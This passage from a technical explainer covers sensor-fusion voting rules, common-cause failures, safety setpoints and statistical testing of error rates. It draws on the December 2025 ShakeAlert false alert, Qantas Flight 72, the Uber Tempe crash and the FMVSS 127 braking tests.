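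A fusion network can only learn to handle broken sensors from examples, and training data rarely contains many. If the camera is the most informative sensor and works in nearly every training example, training does not push the network to work without it. The camera-radar systems that Zhou and colleagues tested depended on the camera in this way. Engineers also can't remove the camera's contribution as a separate term when it fails, because the network's layers have mixed the sensors' features together.

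Designers can reduce this dependence by blanking a random sensor in some of the training examples. They can measure it by replaying the same recorded test drives with each sensor blanked, frozen or distorted in turn, and comparing the fused model with one trained on the remaining sensors alone. If the fused model does worse, it is failing to use information that the intact sensors still provide.

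Weights that engineers set by hand can create the same dependence. ShakeAlert, the earthquake-warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates on the West Coast, estimates magnitude with several algorithms. These include EPIC, which uses only the first four or five seconds of data from each station, and FinDer, which follows the fault as it breaks. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how an older version gave EPIC's estimate far more weight than FinDer's. The data links did not work properly during the magnitude 7.1 earthquake at Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019, but even if they had, the combined estimate could not have reached 7.1. People could not have received a usable warning anywhere with recorded shaking of intensity 7 or more, on a scale where 6 is strong.

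A single station can have too much influence as well. USGS slides describe an earthquake whose first alert areas were based on an estimated magnitude of 5.7. Five seconds later, the estimate was 4.9. One station was so close that the stronger second waves arrived within EPIC's time window and inflated that station's reading. EPIC also gave close stations extra weight because they had more data. USGS removed the station from its list.

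### When sensors fail together

The voting figures above multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from one shared cause, such as a power surge that makes all three report at once. The shared cause then occurs in 0.1% of decisions, and the AND rule can't filter it out, so the rule's false-alarm rate rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

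| Rule | False-alarm rate, independent sensors | False-alarm rate, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.0001% | 0.10% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| OR | 2.97% | 2.78% |

The AND rule has now lost nearly all its advantage over the 2-of-3 vote, but it still misses 14% of events, while the 2-of-3 vote misses under 1%. Misses can share a cause too, such as fog that blinds every optical sensor. If a tenth of each sensor's misses are shared, the OR rule misses 0.5% of events, about 40 times as many as before.

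Engineers in industrial safety use the beta-factor model for this. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause and affect all the redundant components at once. If each of n sensors gives a false alarm with probability p, the chance that they all do so together is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, but the first does not depend on n. With p at 1% and β at 10%, the false-alarm rate of an AND rule stays at 0.1% with three, five or fifty sensors. Getting below that level requires better sensors or fewer shared causes.

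The model is crude because it assumes that a cause of failure affects either one sensor or all of them. A faulty cable, for example, may affect three out of five. More detailed versions use separate shares for causes that affect two sensors, three sensors and so on, but each share is another number to estimate.

Designers can check for dependence by recording all the sensors when no event is present. Over 100,000 decisions under these conditions, two independent sensors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would both give a false alarm about 10 times. With a β of 10%, this would happen about 108 times, a difference that is easy to detect. However, a recording of a few days will not reveal a fault that occurs once in several years. To find such faults, someone has to trace the power supplies, data links, software and maintenance crews that the sensors share, and check whether they measure the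 same physical effect. Sensors of different types, such as a radar and a camera, usually have less in common than two sensors of the same type.

### The false alert of 4 December 2025

At 8:07 a.m. Pacific time on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake 23 km east of Carson City, Nevada, although no earthquake had occurred.

The system combines data from nearly 1,700 stations of its own in California, Oregon and Washington with data from neighbouring states. Software estimates an earthquake's location and magnitude from its first waves and predicts the shaking. If the estimated magnitude is at least 5.0, the government's Wireless Emergency Alerts go to phones where the expected intensity is at least 4. The phone app MyShake uses lower limits, a magnitude of 4.5 and an intensity of 3. The false estimate exceeded both magnitude limits.

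ShakeAlert also had a voting rule. Its chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, told Fox 5 DC in *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that an alert needs data from at least four sensors, placed about 20 km apart. *Implementation of a Machine Learning Classifier* (2024) reports that EPIC can work with as little as one second of data from one station and half a second from each of three others.

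The summary ShakeAlert (2025) produced five minutes after the alert lists five stations. It predicted moderate shaking in Carson City about seven seconds after the message and weak shaking in Sacramento, 186 km away. Phones as far away as San Francisco received alerts. Staff who monitor the system around the clock checked the data, saw that the alert was false and removed the event from the USGS website.

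On the day of the false alert, scientists were considering a software error. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reported a week later that, according to preliminary findings from the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, a faulty power system at one station had played a role. Angie Lux, a scientist at the Berkeley laboratory that helps run ShakeAlert, said the station had caused data transmission problems and that the system should have discarded the bad data. Operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations.

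In January 2026, USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gave a fuller account, still preliminary:

| Stations | Cause of the false reading |
|---|---|
| Three | Malfunctioning communications between Reno and the ShakeAlert processing centres |
| One | A malfunctioning seismometer |
| One | Local noise in a built-up area |

The five votes therefore had only three separate causes. The communications fault supplied three of the four stations that the rule required, so while the link was faulty, one more false reading was enough to meet the count. City noise is common at urban stations, although USGS says it is rarely strong enough to matter. Other safeguards should have identified the signals as false, but USGS says they "proved insufficient".

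This kind of fault had happened before. USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes* describes two days in February 2011 when broken telemetry (the equipment that transmits the readings) made the University of Utah's network report many earthquakes around Yellowstone, including one of magnitude 4.6. Most were false. PB Monthly's *Computer glitch causes USGS to incorrect report 4.0 quake off Southern California* (2022) describes how noise in the Southern California network triggered four stations in April 2022 and led USGS to report a magnitude 4.0 earthquake that had not happened. ShakeAlert sent no message that time.

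Running several algorithms in parallel offers limited protection against such faults. EPIC and FinDer analyse the data differently, but a bad data link can corrupt the input of both. ShakeAlert's third algorithm uses different instruments, which measure how far the ground has moved by satellite positioning. However, it estimates only the magnitude and depends on the other two for the location.

USGS says it is changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers. A version of EPIC with a machine-learning classifier meant to reject false triggers had been running in real time since April 2023. Such a filter makes each vote more reliable, but if it misses a fault at one station, it can miss the same fault at every station that has it.

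### Real waves, phantom earthquakes

On the night of Monday 23 March 2026, USGS reported several more earthquakes in Northern California that had not happened. SFist lists two offshore and others near Bonny Doon, Point Reyes, Yreka and Shaver Lake, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8. The reports came from the automatic detection system that supplies the USGS earthquake website. They set off no phone alarms, and their magnitudes were well below ShakeAlert's thresholds for public alerts, so they were not a second ShakeAlert failure after the one in December.

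SFist mentions signal interference and processing errors as general possibilities but gives no specific cause. A distant earthquake is a likely cause. Seismology.be's *Tonga Islands* (2026) records a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, 230 km deep, at 9:38 p.m. Pacific time that evening. Its first waves would have reached California about 11 minutes later, at about 9:49. Newsbomb's *Τεχνικό πρόβλημα της USGS προκάλεσε ψευδείς ειδοποιήσεις για σεισμό* puts the false reports within a minute of each other, shortly before 10 p.m., which is consistent with that arrival time.

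SFist's time for one of them, 8:48 p.m., does not fit, because it is before the Tonga earthquake. It is almost exactly an hour too early, so the automated account that SFist relied on may have used standard time instead of daylight-saving time.

USGS has documented the same effect many times. In May 2015, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake more than 660 km below the sea off Japan caused false earthquake detections in Northern California. Waves from deep earthquakes arrive abruptly, so the software can mistake them for waves from local earthquakes. PNSN's *Why earthquakes disappear* reports that one distant earthquake caused an early-warning system then being demonstrated in the Pacific Northwest to send five false warnings of magnitude 5 to 6. Such errors still happen. *No Earthquake After All Near Hetch Hetchy* reports a false magnitude 3.0 in California caused by a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in Russia.

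Requiring more stations to agree does not help here, because every station is working and the ground beneath it is moving. A higher required count may even give false confidence, since a wave that crosses the whole state can trigger hundreds of stations. The system has to test something else, such as whether the waves reach the stations in the order and with the delays that a local source would produce.

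### What a stricter vote would cost

After the December alert, an obvious response would be to require more stations. The benefit would be small. *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* counts 95 events with an estimated magnitude of at least 4.5 between October 2019 and September 2023, and 94 of them were real earthquakes. (Lux nevertheless described the December 2025 alert as the system's first mistaken warning, so the one exception may never have reached the public.)

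If the preventable damage is ten times the cost of acting, the formula for the share of preventable loss saved gives 89.9% for an alert system with one false alert for every 94 correct ones and no misses. A stricter rule that eliminated the false alert would raise this to 90.0%, but if it also missed one earthquake in twenty, the share would fall to 85.5%. This calculation leaves out lost trust and treats all earthquakes as equally harmful, but trust would have to be worth a great deal for the stricter rule to be better.

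Delay matters even when a system detects every event. On 5 December 2024, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in Northern California, where few stations were nearby. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first estimate came 15 seconds after the earthquake began, with a magnitude of 5.6 and a location 10 km off. The FinDer algorithm produced its first estimate three seconds later. About five million alerts reached phones, and the maximum possible warning time for places with potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds.

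The first waves travel at roughly 6 km per second. If the rule had required two more stations, each 20 km farther away than the last, the first alert would have come about seven seconds later. A place with 55 seconds of warning would still have had 48, but one with 12 seconds would have had only 5, and the places with the shortest warnings would have had none. McGuire and colleagues expect people to need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on, and delivery to many phones takes up to 5 seconds more. The delay would therefore mainly harm people near the earthquake, who usually face the strongest shaking.

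Stricter filtering of individual stations could also have made the first estimate less accurate in this case. Lux and colleagues found that an early false trigger at one station happened to keep the estimated location, and therefore the magnitude, accurate. They list the handling of such triggers among the system's problems. Because the trigger helped only by luck, the good first estimate is weaker evidence for the four-station rule than it appears.

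Extra stations improve the estimates. For a magnitude 4.3 earthquake off Eureka in July 2025, ShakeAlert (2025) lists only four stations within 100 km. The first message came after 15.8 seconds and gave a magnitude of 5.3 and a location about 80 km off. By the final message, 88 stations had contributed and the estimated magnitude had fallen to 4.5. Requiring at least five stations might have prevented the excessive first estimate, but the system would have had to wait for waves to travel more than 100 km, which would have delayed the warning for a large earthquake in the same place.

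Raising the magnitude threshold would not have solved the December problem either. McGuire and colleagues found that the threshold could rise to about 5.5 without harming performance in large earthquakes, but the false estimate of 5.9 would still have exceeded it. The first estimate for Cape Mendocino would have exceeded it by only 0.1.

ShakeAlert already limits the first alert to a 100 km radius for five seconds so that later data can correct an early mistake. In December the magnitude estimate stayed at 5.9 from the first message to the last, so delaying the wider alert did not lead to a correction.

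Counting all stations behind one communications link as a single vote would target the shared cause. On 4 December, the five stations would then have produced three votes, one short of the minimum. At Cape Mendocino, the effect would have depended on how many links the nearest stations used. Where the nearest stations all share one link, the system would have to wait for more distant stations. The rule would therefore work best if USGS also gave sparse areas a second link.

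## Choosing the safety margin and how long a signal must last

Waiting for more seismometers to detect shaking makes an earthquake alert more reliable but later. The same trade-off applies to a system with a single pressure gauge or radar. Its designer chooses how far short of the dangerous value to set the threshold, and how long the reading must stay past it before the system acts.

### Setting the threshold back from the dangerous value

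Nuclear and process plants have a formal method for choosing the safety margin. Engineers start from the safety limit, the value that the plant must never exceed, and work backwards to the threshold, which they call a setpoint or trip. According to guidance from the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2000), an accident analysis establishes a value below the safety limit, called the analytical limit. A shutdown that starts by the time the plant reaches the analytical limit will end even the worst excursion before the safety limit. The gap between the two limits allows for slow valves and for pressure that keeps rising after the trip.

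A second gap, between the analytical limit and the setpoint, allows for instrument error. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* also covers instrument maintenance, because sensor drift between checks uses up this margin.

Suppose the analytical limit is 100 and the reading has three independent sources of error: 1.5 from the sensor, 1.0 from temperature and 0.5 from the electronics. Each figure is a 95% range, so the sensor's error stays within ±1.5 in 95% of cases. Independent errors combine by the root sum of squares:

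√(1.5² + 1.0² + 0.5²) = √3.5 = 1.87

The highest permissible trip is 100 − 1.87 = 98.13, which the designer rounds down to 98.1. If the errors are normally distributed, the true value is already above 100 in about 2.5% of cases when the reading reaches the trip. If the three figures were standard deviations, that share would be 16%, and the same protection would need a margin of 3.67 and a trip at 96.3. The designer therefore has to check which kind of figure a data sheet gives.

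The root sum of squares is valid only for independent errors. For two errors with standard deviations a and b and correlation ρ, the variance of the sum is

a² + b² + 2ρab

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the last term disappears. Large errors then seldom coincide and often partly cancel. If one cause, such as heat, pushes both errors in the same direction and in proportion, ρ is 1 and the expression becomes (a + b)², so the errors add directly. If all three errors in the example share such a cause, the margin is 3.0 and the trip is 97.0. If only the two largest do, they add up to 2.5, which combines with the independent 0.5 to give a margin of 2.55 and a trip at 97.4.

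Adding everything directly to be safe increases false trips. If readings in normal operation vary around 94 with a standard deviation of 1, about one in 48,000 exceeds 98.1, but one in 740 exceeds 97.0. Whether 65 times as many false trips are acceptable depends on how harmful a false trip is compared with a missed one.

### What confirmation costs

Emergency braking leaves much less room for margins. Stöckle (2022), in *Robust Design of Sensors and Functions in Vehicular Safety*, considers a car that is 10 m from an obstacle, travels at 10 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s². It needs 5 m to stop, so it must start braking within 0.5 seconds. To satisfy customers, it must also stop no more than 0.5 m short of the obstacle, so it must not brake before 0.45 seconds, which leaves a window of 0.05 seconds.

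The sensor in this example takes 1,000 readings a second. If the car brakes on the first reading below the threshold, each reading is another chance for an error to trigger the brakes. Suppose the errors in distance are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the threshold is a time to collision of 0.51 seconds. By a rough calculation, the car would brake too early in about 70% of approaches. Requiring three low readings in a row would reduce this to under 1%, but the car would then brake too late in roughly one approach in eight. A designer who adds a persistence requirement usually has to move the threshold as well.

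However, errors a thousandth of a second apart are seldom independent. A reflection that distorts the signal for 0.02 seconds corrupts twenty readings in a row, enough to satisfy a requirement for three. Designers should therefore base the persistence requirement on how long disturbances last, then convert that time into a number of samples.

Requiring consecutive readings can also delay the response to a real event, because one missed reading resets the count to zero. If rain reduces a sensor's detection rate to 50% per reading, three detections in a row take 14 readings on average. An m-of-n rule, which needs m detections among the last n readings, allows for some missed readings. A 3-of-5 rule takes about seven readings on average in the same rain, but it is more prone to false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per reading, any given five readings satisfy it about once in 100,000 times,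 compared with once in a million for three given readings all being false.

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels 3 m during each tenth of a second of delay. If it brakes at 10 m/s², it needs 45 m to stop. If it starts braking a tenth of a second late, it has 42 m left and hits the obstacle at 28 km/h. If it starts half a second late, it hits at 62 km/h. The designer can compensate by moving the threshold outwards by 3 m for each tenth of a second, but the system must then react to objects that are farther away and harder to identify. The same calculation applies to the plant. If the pressure can rise by 2 units a second and the accident analysis did not include a half-second persistence requirement, the designer must lower the trip setpoint by another unit, from 98.1 to 97.1.

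### Hysteresis and Wald's sequential test

A reading that hovers around a threshold can switch an action on and off repeatedly. Hysteresis uses separate thresholds for starting and stopping, which prevents this without delaying the start of the action. If a valve closes at 98.1 and reopens only below 96.5, readings of 98.0, 98.2, 97.9 and 98.3 close it once, rather than twice as they would with a single threshold of 98.1. The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the usual noise, but a wider gap also makes a false activation last longer.

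Persistence and m-of-n rules treat a reading just past the threshold like one far beyond it. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test whose length depends on the strength of the evidence. After each reading, the system adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to a running total. With a as the acceptable probability of a false alarm and b as that of a miss, the system

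- acts when the total reaches ln((1 − b) / a),
- decides that there is no event when the total falls to ln(b / (1 − a)),
- takes another reading if the total is between these bounds.

Suppose readings have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 when there is no event and 2 during one. A reading x then adds 2x − 2 to the total. If a is 0.1% and b is 1%, the bounds are 6.9 and −4.6. Four readings of 2 bring the total to 8 and trigger the action, but a single reading of 4.5 is also enough. During a real event, the test needs about four readings on average. A test with a fixed number of readings would need eight for the same error rates.

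Some waits are much longer than the average because readings close to 1 hardly change the total. An emergency system therefore also needs a time limit and a default decision for when it expires. The false-alarm probability applies to each run of the test, so if the system takes ten readings a second and restarts the test after every "no event", 0.1% per run can mean as many as a dozen false alarms an hour.

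Like any sum of scores, Wald's total needs a cap on how much each reading can add, in case a sensor breaks. The designer also has to decide what the system should do after it rejects a value. One type of airliner had a serious flaw in this part of its design.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet, and again less than three minutes later. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces both events to how the flight-control computers filtered data on the angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

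Three separate units each supplied a value for this angle. The computers compared the values with their median 25 times a second. If one value differed from the median by more than a set amount for over a second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

For most measurements, the computers used the median itself to control the aircraft. Angle of attack was an exception because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage, while sensor 1 was on the left. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same way, and the median would then come from one of them. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with an extra filter against a bad value in either:

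1. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers kept the last valid average and used it for 1.2 seconds.
2. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they took one new average of sensors 1 and 2. They did not check it against the median or apply their usual limit on how fast the average could change.
3. They then returned to normal operation.

Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest time for which the aircraft could use an old value while manoeuvring. The design therefore forced the computers to accept a new value before they could hold another one. Most faults in sensor 1 did no harm:

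| Fault in sensor 1 | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong for more than 1 second | Computers reject the unit and use sensor 3 instead | No upset |
| One spike shorter than 1 second | Remembered value replaces it | No upset |
| Several short spikes, all over within 1.2 seconds | Same remembered value replaces them | No upset |
| Short spike, then another present 1.2 seconds after the first began | Computers accept the second spike | Possible nose-down command |

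On Flight 72, unit 1 began sending false spikes of 50.6° and marked them as valid, probably because its processor was mislabeling data. One spike started the 1.2-second period but ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit. Another was present when the period ended, and the computers averaged it with the correct 2.3° from sensor 2 to get about 26°. They responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall. Two protective functions together moved the elevators, the control surfaces that raise or lower the nose, by 10°. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's control stick had no effect on pitch.

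A larger error would have done less harm, because if the average had exceeded 30°, the computers would have switched off one of the two functions, which contributed 4° of the 10°.

The two dives injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, including nine of the crew. Twelve people had serious injuries, and hospitals treated another 39. More than 60 passengers had been sitting without their seat belts fastened.

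The filter's record is much worse when measured against occurrences of the sensor fault than against flight hours. The A330 and its sister model, the A340, flew over 28 million hours between 1992 and 2009, and the ATSB found no case other than Flight 72 in which this flaw caused a dive. That rate was within the certification guidance for an effect of this severity, but it mainly reflects how rare the sensor fault was. Investigators know of only three occurrences. In 2006, the fault caused false stall warnings for 30 minutes without affecting the flight path. In December 2008, the crew followed a new procedure and switched the unit off after 28 seconds. On Flight 72, the fault caused two dives.

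Airbus introduced this flaw while trying to fix another. On a test flight in December 1991, an earlier version of the software rejected sensor 1 when sensors 2 and 3 were both temporarily wrong, so Airbus added the 1.2-second period. Its engineers considered spikes and steadily drifting values, and concluded that no single faulty unit could defeat the new design. The supplier's failure analysis of the unit did not include repeated spikes.

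The ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes the redesign after the accident. The new software still averages sensors 1 and 2, but it no longer uses the 1.2-second period. It also monitors each value for oscillation and, if it finds a problem, stops using that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Unlike the Airbus computers, which acted on false data, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, discarded true data about a woman pushing a bicycle across the road on 18 March 2018. This error contributed to her death. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did.

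The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predicted its path from its class and previous positions. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the previous positions. It treated objects in the "other" class as stationary, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

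| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
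| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before. The car travelled nearly 90 m in the 4.4 seconds between. Her earlier positions showed that she was crossing the road, but each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using those positions to predict her path.

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. It then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because of concerns about false alarms. The software was meant to check the hazard during that second while the human operator took control, but it didn't alert the operator when the second began.

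The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. By then the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, and the design did not allow maximum braking just to make a collision less severe. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 63 km/h just before it hit the woman. The operator had spent most of the last six seconds looking down while a personal phone streamed a television show. The NTSB identifies the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash.

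Removing the one-second delay alone would have had only a modest benefit, because the software also capped how quickly braking could build up, at 5 m/s² per second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under this cap would still have reached the woman's position at 50 km/h or more. With Uber's later cap of 20 m/s² per second, the speed would have been below 40 km/h.

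The car had Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber's software switched it off while driving the car, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The simulated car still avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, because slowing down gave her time to leave its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

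After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when it reclassifies the object. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking. This is limited evidence, because Uber was then testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, and the car in Tempe had been travelling at about 70 km/h.

### Testing filters with repeated and alternating inputs

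Both designs lost useful information at a transition. The Airbus computers skipped the comparison with the median when the 1.2 seconds ended, and Uber's software dropped an object's previous positions when its class changed. A test that presents one fault and then returns to normal can miss such flaws.

The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found the Airbus flaw by systematically testing all types of input values in each operating mode, especially during transitions between modes. Airbus told the investigators that testing every combination of inputs was impractical. That is true of a whole flight-control system, but a single filter with two timers is small enough to test thoroughly.

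For instance, a test program could feed the Airbus filter two spikes, each 0.4 seconds long. It could vary the time between their starts from 0.04 to 3 seconds in steps of 0.04 seconds, the interval at which the computers checked the values. Of these 75 spacings, the ten from 0.84 to 1.20 seconds would put the second spike at the unprotected moment. A test with only one spike would never do this, whatever the spike's length. The engineers would need to know which timers the filter contains, but not how the sensor unit might fail.

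The same approach works for the other rules. The golf cart described earlier confirms an object only after three consecutive radar updates, so a tester should try an object that appears in two updates and disappears in every third. The cart's rule would never confirm it, but a 3-of-5 rule would. For a sequential test, the inputs should include one implausibly high reading among normal ones. For hysteresis, they should include a reading that crosses the upper threshold and then settles just above the lower one, so the action may never stop. For software like Uber's, the tester can move an object steadily across the road and switch its class every few tenths of a second. The software passes if it still predicts that the object will keep crossing.

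Some flaws take longer sequences to reproduce. When Airbus simulated the second dive of Flight 72, no simulation with a single 1.2-second period matched the recorded elevator movements, whatever spike values and durations its engineers tried. The scenario that matched had at least four spikes and two 1.2-second periods.

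## Testing whether the error rates are low enough

To estimate how often the finished system will err in use, engineers must count its errors over a known number of trials. The rarer the errors should be, the more trials they need. Feeding awkward sequences into a filter can expose a design flaw, but it doesn't measure the error rate.

### How a required rate becomes a test distance

Suppose a carmaker wants to show that its emergency braking causes fewer than one false activation per 10 million km. Its test cars drive n km without a single one. If the true rate is p per kilometre and each kilometre is an independent trial, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−pn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

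e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

If the true rate were above 3/n per km, cars driving n km would have more than a 95% chance of at least one false activation. Setting 3/n to one in 10 million makes n 30 million km. Driving day and night at an average of 60 km/h, 100 cars would take about seven months to cover that distance.

The same formula works for misses. To show that a car misses fewer than 1% of obstacles, testers need about 300 obstacles in a row without a miss. The golf cart described earlier braked in all 33 of its tests with a real threat, which gives an upper bound of 8.7% on its miss rate, so it could still miss one threat in twelve.

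A clean record is also hard to achieve, even for a system that meets the requirement. A system that truly averages one false activation per 30 million km, three times better than required, has only a 37% chance of driving 30 million km without one. For a 90% chance, it would have to be nearly 30 times better than required.

Carmakers can avoid this problem by driving farther and allowing some errors. The Clopper-Pearson method gives the bound for any number of errors. For k errors in n trials, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that solves

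Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) = 0.05

At this rate, k or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time. With k = 0, the formula reduces to the one above. The table shows the distance needed to demonstrate a rate below one error per 10 million km, and how often a system with a third of that rate would pass.

| False activations allowed | Test distance | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
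| 0 | 30 million km | 37% |
| 1 | 47 million km | 53% |
| 3 | 78 million km | 74% |
| 10 | 170 million km | 97% |

The method also gives a lower bound, the rate at which k or more errors would occur only 5% of the time. The golf cart's camera check missed one of 159 obstacles, or 0.6%, but the bounds on its miss rate are 0.03% and 3%. The likelihood ratio for a failed check, estimated at nearly 80, could therefore be anywhere from about 17 to 1,500.

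The team has to set the distance and the allowed number of errors in advance. Suppose the true rate is one false activation per 10 million km, and the team restarts the count after each one without fixing the cause. Each attempt has a 5% chance of reaching 30 million clean kilometres, so ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one clean record. If the team does change the software, the new version needs its own record, because the change may have introduced a new fault.

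Kilometres are not really independent either. A fleet that drives the same 100 km route 300,000 times covers 30 million km but tests only 100 km of road. If a certain type of bridge sets off the brakes and the route has no such bridge, more laps will never reveal the problem. The bound applies only to the mix of roads, traffic and weather in which the cars drove.

### Separate data for choosing and testing

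Testing a threshold on the same data used to choose it makes the results look too good. Suppose a team compares 20 versions of a trigger rule on 1,000 recorded scenes without an obstacle, and every version has a true false-alarm rate of 0.3%. Each version has a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in the 1,000 scenes. If their errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version raises none. The team would pick that version and calculate 0.3% as the upper bound on its false-alarm rate, although that is its actual rate. On 1,000 new scenes, it would have a 95% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

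The ranking method for Neyman-Pearson thresholds described earlier accounts for choosing one threshold from a sample, but not for choosing the best of several versions on that sample, so the chosen version still needs to be tested on new data. The team should also split its recordings by drive rather than by image, because consecutive images are so similar that a random split would put near-copies of the same scene on both sides.

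Average accuracy is a poor measure even on new data. If an obstacle appears once in 100,000 decisions, a system that never brakes is right 99.999% of the time. Two systems with the same accuracy can also differ greatly in their worst errors. Suppose each raises 100 false alarms in a million decisions. If one system's false alarms all score just above the threshold, raising the threshold slightly removes them. But if the other's score higher than every real obstacle, any threshold that removes them would also stop the system from braking when it should.

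Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied this problem in classifiers that answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. They compared these classifiers with ideal ones that are right equally often but rank all their correct answers above all their wrong ones. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, its ideal counterpart makes no errors among the 90% of answers with the highest confidence. Real classifiers make some errors among those answers, and temperature scaling, which leaves the ranking unchanged, did not remove them.

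They also give the sampling error of such accuracy estimates, which is proportional to √(ln(1/δ) / n), where δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. With the standard constant from Hoeffding's inequality, which their proof uses, a million cases and a δ of 5% give an error of 0.12 percentage points. That is precise enough for estimating an accuracy of 90%, but not a false-alarm rate of one in a million. If the same million cases contain no false alarms, the 3/n formula gives an upper bound of 0.0003%, about 400 times tighter, so counting the errors above the threshold directly is better. Looking through the hundred highest-scoring obstacle-free scenes can also reveal a common cause of false alarms, such as a type of road sign.

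### Replay, simulation, track tests and silent running

Few companies can drive 30 million km for every software update, so they combine several kinds of evidence.

Replaying recorded drives is the cheapest way to test a new version on data from real roads. Engineers feed the stored sensor data into the software and count how often it would have braked. The recording comes from a car that kept going, and it doesn't change when the new software decides to brake, so a replay can show that a false activation would start but not how it would end. If the cars saved data only when the old version braked or nearly braked, the archive will also lack the scenes in which only the new version errs. Much of the archive becomes obsolete when the cars get a new radar.

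In a simulation, the car does react, and engineers can create thousands of emergencies that would be too dangerous or too rare to wait for. But a simulator contains only what someone has modelled, so simulated radar, for example, may lack the odd reflections that cause false activations. A million simulated drives without an error are strong evidence of a low error rate in the simulator, but the rate on the road may be very different. Engineers can check the simulator by simulating tests that they have also run on a track and comparing the results.

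Track tests use the real car, sensors and brakes, but produce few trials. In the research behind NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the tests with another vehicle included five to seven runs for each car, scenario and speed. Seven runs without a collision give an upper bound of 35% on the failure rate. Adding runs isn't always simple, because a car that hits the target may knock its own sensors out of alignment and invalidate later runs.

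Engineers can collect the most data by running the rule silently in customers' cars, where the software records the decisions it makes during normal driving but doesn't control the brakes. If 100,000 cars each drive 40 km a day, they cover 30 million km in just over a week. That week may include no snow, though, and someone must still work out which decisions were wrong. If the software would have braked but the driver carried on without trouble, it was probably a false alarm, but if the driver swerved, the software may have been right. To find misses, engineers can search for moments when the driver braked hard and the software did nothing. Silent running also can't show how drivers would react to the braking.

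These methods work best together. Engineers can use silent running to find the situations that cause false alarms, replay to check whether a new version handles them, and track tests to check whether the real brakes respond as the simulation predicts.

### The two false-activation tests in FMVSS 127

The American standard for emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, relies on track tests. As issued in May 2024, it includes two scenarios in which a car must not brake hard, but it sets no maximum number of false activations per kilometre.

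Appendix C describes both. In each, the car approaches at 80 km/h in daylight:

- A steel plate measuring 2.4 by 3.7 m and 25 mm thick lies flat in the middle of the car's path.
- Two stationary dummy vehicles stand in the neighbouring lanes, 4.5 m apart, and the car drives between them.

Testers run each scenario with and without pressing the brake pedal. When they press it, they first release the accelerator, no later than 2.1 seconds before the car would reach the plate or the dummies (about 47 m away), and then brake at 1.1 seconds (about 24 m away).

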